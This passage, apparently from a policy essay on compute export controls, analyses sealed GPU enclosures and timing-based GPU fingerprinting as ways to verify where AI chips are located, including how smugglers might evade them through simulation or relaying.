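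An owner might have copied the key or replaced the GPU before the retrofit, so someone the regulator trusts would have to test each unit, create a new key inside the enclosure and supervise the installation. GPUs already in China would stay outside the scheme.

### Objections to sealed accelerators

Sealing an accelerator makes it hard to repair, and larger enclosures need to be opened more often. If each GPU had a 5% chance per year of needing work inside the enclosure, an enclosure with eight GPUs would have a 34% chance of needing to be opened that year, and one with 72 GPUs almost 98%. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the system can tolerate some failures, as solid-state drives do with spare memory. But spares cost money, and some network layouts can't easily work around a failed chip. Small enclosures need opening less often, but each product needs a separate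 design.

False alarms are expensive if the enclosure responds by destroying the GPU. If 0.1% of 10,000 enclosures triggered by mistake each year, they would destroy ten GPUs, worth $300,000 in total. An average loss of $30 per GPU a year might be acceptable, but a faulty batch of sensors or a rough shipment could trigger hundreds of enclosures at once. For export control, a gentler response would be to erase the key and require an inspection. The smuggler would still have a working GPU, though, so this response should be combined with a licence that the GPU needs in order to run.

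A hidden flaw could affect every enclosure of the same design. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the four products that had the highest US government rating for cryptographic modules in April 2025, but researchers had broken an older IBM device. They think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. CNAS warns that commercial hardware protections usually aren't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. The important figure for smuggling, as with key extraction, is the cost per device once a method works.

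FlexHEG's supporters also want rival states to trust it, which is much harder than satisfying one country's export authority. Each side would worry that the other had hidden a way to spy on its chips or switch them off. Petrie and Aarne propose a public design, scans of randomly chosen chips, and several guarantee processors, made by different manufacturers, that check one another's results. Petrie and colleagues add that all parties would have to be satisfied with how the supply chain is monitored.

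Openness may conflict with physical security, because makers of tamper-responding products often keep their defences secret. Requiring both the United States and China to approve new firmware would prevent either from secretly adding a restriction, but it would also let either block the repair of a flaw it was exploiting.

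## Recognising a die by its measured behaviour instead of a stored key

A binding protects a stored key but usually requires new hardware. Tee and Happel propose a software-only way to recognise a GPU without a stored key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between dies, so GPUs of the same model vary slightly in how fast their parts respond. A trusted party could measure these response times on each GPU before its sale, store the result as a fingerprint, and recognise the GPU later by measuring it again.

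Unlike a physically unclonable function, the scheme doesn't turn these differences into a signing key. The measurement itself is the answer.

The measurement has to involve timing, because GPUs of the same model normally produce the same arithmetic results. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* describes running AI models on dozens of combinations of hardware and software. Each combination almost always reproduced its own results exactly, and results differed consistently between combinations. Those differences could identify the kind of system that produced an output, but not the individual GPU.

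### A race to a shared counter

The H200 has 132 processing units that work in parallel. Tee and Happel, building on earlier work by Hohentanner and colleagues, make these units race to add 1 to a shared counter. Each unit records the value it found there, which shows its place in the order of arrival. That order depends on tiny delays inside the GPU.

If the race were always the same, an owner could record the result once and replay it. The server therefore sends a seed, a number that determines which thread (strand of work) in each unit takes part and how long it waits first. Both change from round to round. A check works as follows:

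1. Before the sale, a trusted party runs the race on the GPU with many random seeds and stores the results.
2. Later, a landmark server sends one of those seeds, which it has never used before, and starts its clock.
3. The GPU runs the race and returns the result.
4. The server stops its clock and compares the result with the stored ones.

Two runs on the same GPU differ slightly, so the server looks for the closest match. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the *i*th values in two results, the distance between the results is

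*D* = Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the race ten times on each GPU for each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs for registration and the other two for testing. The closest registered result came from the right GPU for 98.8% of single runs (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Taking the better match of two runs identified the right GPU every time (98.5% to 100%). In another test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different results, so a recorded answer to one seed would not pass as the answer to another.

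Registration would be slow but feasible. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so the eight runs for each seed take about 23 seconds. Weekly checks for four years would need 208 seeds, or about 80 minutes of measurement per GPU.

Tee and Happel's experiment is too small to show how often two GPUs behave alike. There are 276 pairs among 24 GPUs, but about 50 million among 10,000. If one pair in 10,000 were too similar to tell apart, the experiment would probably not have included such a pair, yet a registry of 10,000 GPUs would contain about 5,000 of them. A smuggler who owned both GPUs in a pair could send one abroad and use the other to respond to identity checks on both.

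### DrawnApart and the tracking of web users

The idea comes from research on online privacy. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) investigated whether websites could use graphics processors to recognise visitors who had deleted their cookies. Its web page gave the processor a series of drawing tasks, each designed to keep particular processing units busy much longer than the rest, and timed each task.

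The tests covered 88 devices in nine groups of similar hardware. Among ten PCs with the same Nvidia graphics card, the best version of the method identified the right one 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Among 23 identical Intel PCs, it was right 63.7% of the time. When the researchers swapped the processors of two PCs, the fingerprint moved with the processor, which is good evidence that it comes from the silicon rather than the rest of the computer.

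They then collected about 370,000 fingerprints from 2,550 volunteers' devices over seven months. Adding the method to an existing tracking technique increased the typical tracking time for a weekly visitor from 17.5 to 28 days. The largest increase was 67%, for visits every six days.

On its own, the method did much worse in this larger group. With one earlier recording session per device, it picked the right device 5.4% of the time. That is about a hundred times better than guessing, but a regulator could not rely on it. Data-centre GPUs should be easier to recognise, because browsers limit access to the processor and the volunteers were using their computers for other things. Even so, the drop suggests that results from 24 GPUs may not hold for thousands.

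### Transplanting, simulation and relaying

The computing units themselves produce a behavioural fingerprint, so a smuggler cannot leave a small part in Johor to answer identity checks for them. This would also help with packages such as the MI300X, whose identity key may be on a die that does no AI computing, because a package stripped of its computing dies could not produce the fingerprint.

A measurement might also confirm that both dies of a Blackwell GPU are present. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) timed memory reads on a B200, one of Nvidia's two-die Blackwell GPUs. Its processing units fell into two groups of 74, and reading memory attached to the other die took about 30 clock cycles longer.

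The owner has no key to copy, so cloning the GPU means simulating its answers. Before sending the GPU abroad, the owner can run the race as often as it likes. With 4.3 billion seeds, recording every answer would take almost 400 years, but one month would yield about 900,000 examples for training a model to predict the rest. If the model were accurate and fast enough, a computer in Johor could use it to answer for the missing GPU. Tee and Happel say the scheme is secure only if no model can do this, which they have not tested.

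*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) measured how long each of an L40's 142 processing units took to read from 256 places in the GPU's shared cache. Two L40s had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but their patterns differed enough for a classifier to tell them apart every time. There is some reason for concern about relying on these patterns to identify a die. A formula with two numbers for each processing unit and two for each place in the cache explained 98% of the variation within one L40, so an owner could store a good approximation of the whole pattern in about 800 numbers.

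Tee and Happel's race is more complicated than this pattern, but it probably depends on similar delays, so such a table might be a useful starting point for a simulator. The behaviour has to be repeatable for the registry to recognise it, and that repeatability also makes it easier to model.

The registry also becomes a target because, unlike a list of public keys, it must stay secret. A thief who obtained the unused seeds and their stored results could answer future checks from any computer, without simulating anything.

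Relaying still works, because the genuine GPU in China can run the race and send the right result to Johor. Alpay and Alpay claim that a fingerprint prevents this because a proxy cannot reproduce the registered GPU's pattern, but the proxy only needs to request the measurements from the genuine GPU or, if the test never changes, replay old ones.

Their location evidence does not solve this. They used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices, to time connections to the server containing the B200. The timings placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. But these connections did not involve the GPU. Alpay and Alpay combine the GPU's fingerprint and the network timings in one certificate, which protects both from later changes but does not prove that they came from the same place.

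### A 1% speed-up hides 2,900 kilometres

The landmark server therefore has to time the race, which is much harder than timing a signature. The race takes about 2,900 milliseconds, so an owner who makes it 1% faster saves 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the delay from 2,900 kilometres of fibre. Hiding a relay from Hainan to Singapore would require a speed-up of only 0.7%.

Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might improve the code or run the GPU faster than normal. If the race depended entirely on the GPU's clock, raising it from 1,980 to 2,000 megahertz would be enough. The change might also alter the fingerprint, but they did not test this. They also don't report how much the duration varies between honest runs, which a regulator would also have to allow for.

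Speeding up a shorter race would save less time. Laor and colleagues also built a prototype in which processing units raced for a lock that only one could hold at a time. The race took 150 milliseconds and identified ten Intel PCs with 98% accuracy. Speeding it up by 1% would hide only 150 kilometres of distance. Laor and Oren's *LockedApart* later used a similar race that was 16 times faster than the drawing method on PCs with Nvidia cards and 310 times faster on phones. They tested only six PCs and four phones, and it isn't clear whether such short races could distinguish thousands of data-centre GPUs.

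The server could also divide the race into stages and send each new seed only after receiving the previous answer. A relay then adds its delay at every stage. If the stages take a total time *S* to compute, the owner speeds them up by a fraction *p* and there are *n* stages, the distance it can hide is

*d* = *pvS*/(2*n*),

where *v* is the speed of the signal. With 100 stages of 29 milliseconds each, a 1% speed-up would hide only 29 kilometres. The relay from Hainan would add about 20 milliseconds a hundred times, or two seconds in total. Honest network delays would accumulate too, so the regulator would need to allow for them, and someone would have to show that such short stages still identify a GPU.

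Without an improvement of this kind, the fingerprint would be a weak backup for a signing key. A smuggler who had copied the key could use the copy in Johor to pass a strict timing check, then have the GPU in China run the race, which has a much looser time limit.

### Fingerprints that change with age and conditions

Unlike a stored key, which either works or doesn't, a fingerprint can gradually become harder to match. Tee and Happel acknowledge that their fingerprints may not be stable. They have not tested whether a GPU remains recognisable after years of use, transport, power cuts or large changes in temperature.

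The other studies give mixed evidence:

| Study | What stayed stable | What caused trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Laor and colleagues | Temperatures from 26.4 to 37 °C made no difference | Accuracy on ten PCs was 50.3% after restarts, compared with 93.0% in the main test |
| Alpay and Alpay | An RTX 5090's pattern barely changed during six hours of heavy use | They did not test longer periods |
| Alpay and Başaran | An L40's overall pattern did not change during an hour of heavy use | A model trained on an idle L40 could no longer tell its processing units apart under load |

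The last problem was largely fixable. The model's accuracy fell to 8.5% under load, but a model trained under load reached 91.4%. Tee and Happel similarly suggest registering each GPU under a range of conditions or correcting for predictable changes.

Ageing is harder to allow for in advance. The registry could update a GPU's fingerprint as it drifts, but an owner might use the update to register a different GPU. An inspector would probably have to confirm any large change, which would remove some of the savings from checking over the network.

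A looser match would reduce false alarms but make impersonation easier. *DrawnApart* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, longer version dated July 2026) examines this trade-off for website logins. The researchers tested whether a fingerprint could reveal that a computer was misreporting its type of graphics hardware. When the test was strict enough to catch 99% of impostors, it accepted only 19.4% of honest visits. A website can ask rejected visitors for a second proof of identity, but a regulator might have to send an inspector.

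### Secret tests as a defence against simulation

Tee and Happel propose countering simulation by developing many different fingerprinting functions and keeping some of them secret. Even a smuggler who could simulate every known function would not know what the next check might involve. This could be a good deterrent, because smugglers could no longer be sure that a decoy they prepared would pass.

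The trusted party has to run each function on every GPU before the sale, so functions can't be created as needed, and people at the factory might leak them. The first check that uses a function also reveals it to the owner, who can then start collecting examples to simulate it. If the regulator wanted a new function for every monthly check over four years, it would need 48, each with its own accuracy and timing tests. A relay would get around all 48 unless the time limits were strict, because the genuine GPU can run a function its owner has never seen.

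No one appears to have published a test of Tee and Happel's method on a larger fleet, or an attempt to simulate it. A regulator could commission both. One team could measure a thousand GPUs before and after transport and several months of use. Another could receive the code and a few GPUs for a month, then try to answer new seeds without those GPUs. The second team should also try to speed up the race, since a gain of less than 1% could be enough to defeat the location check.
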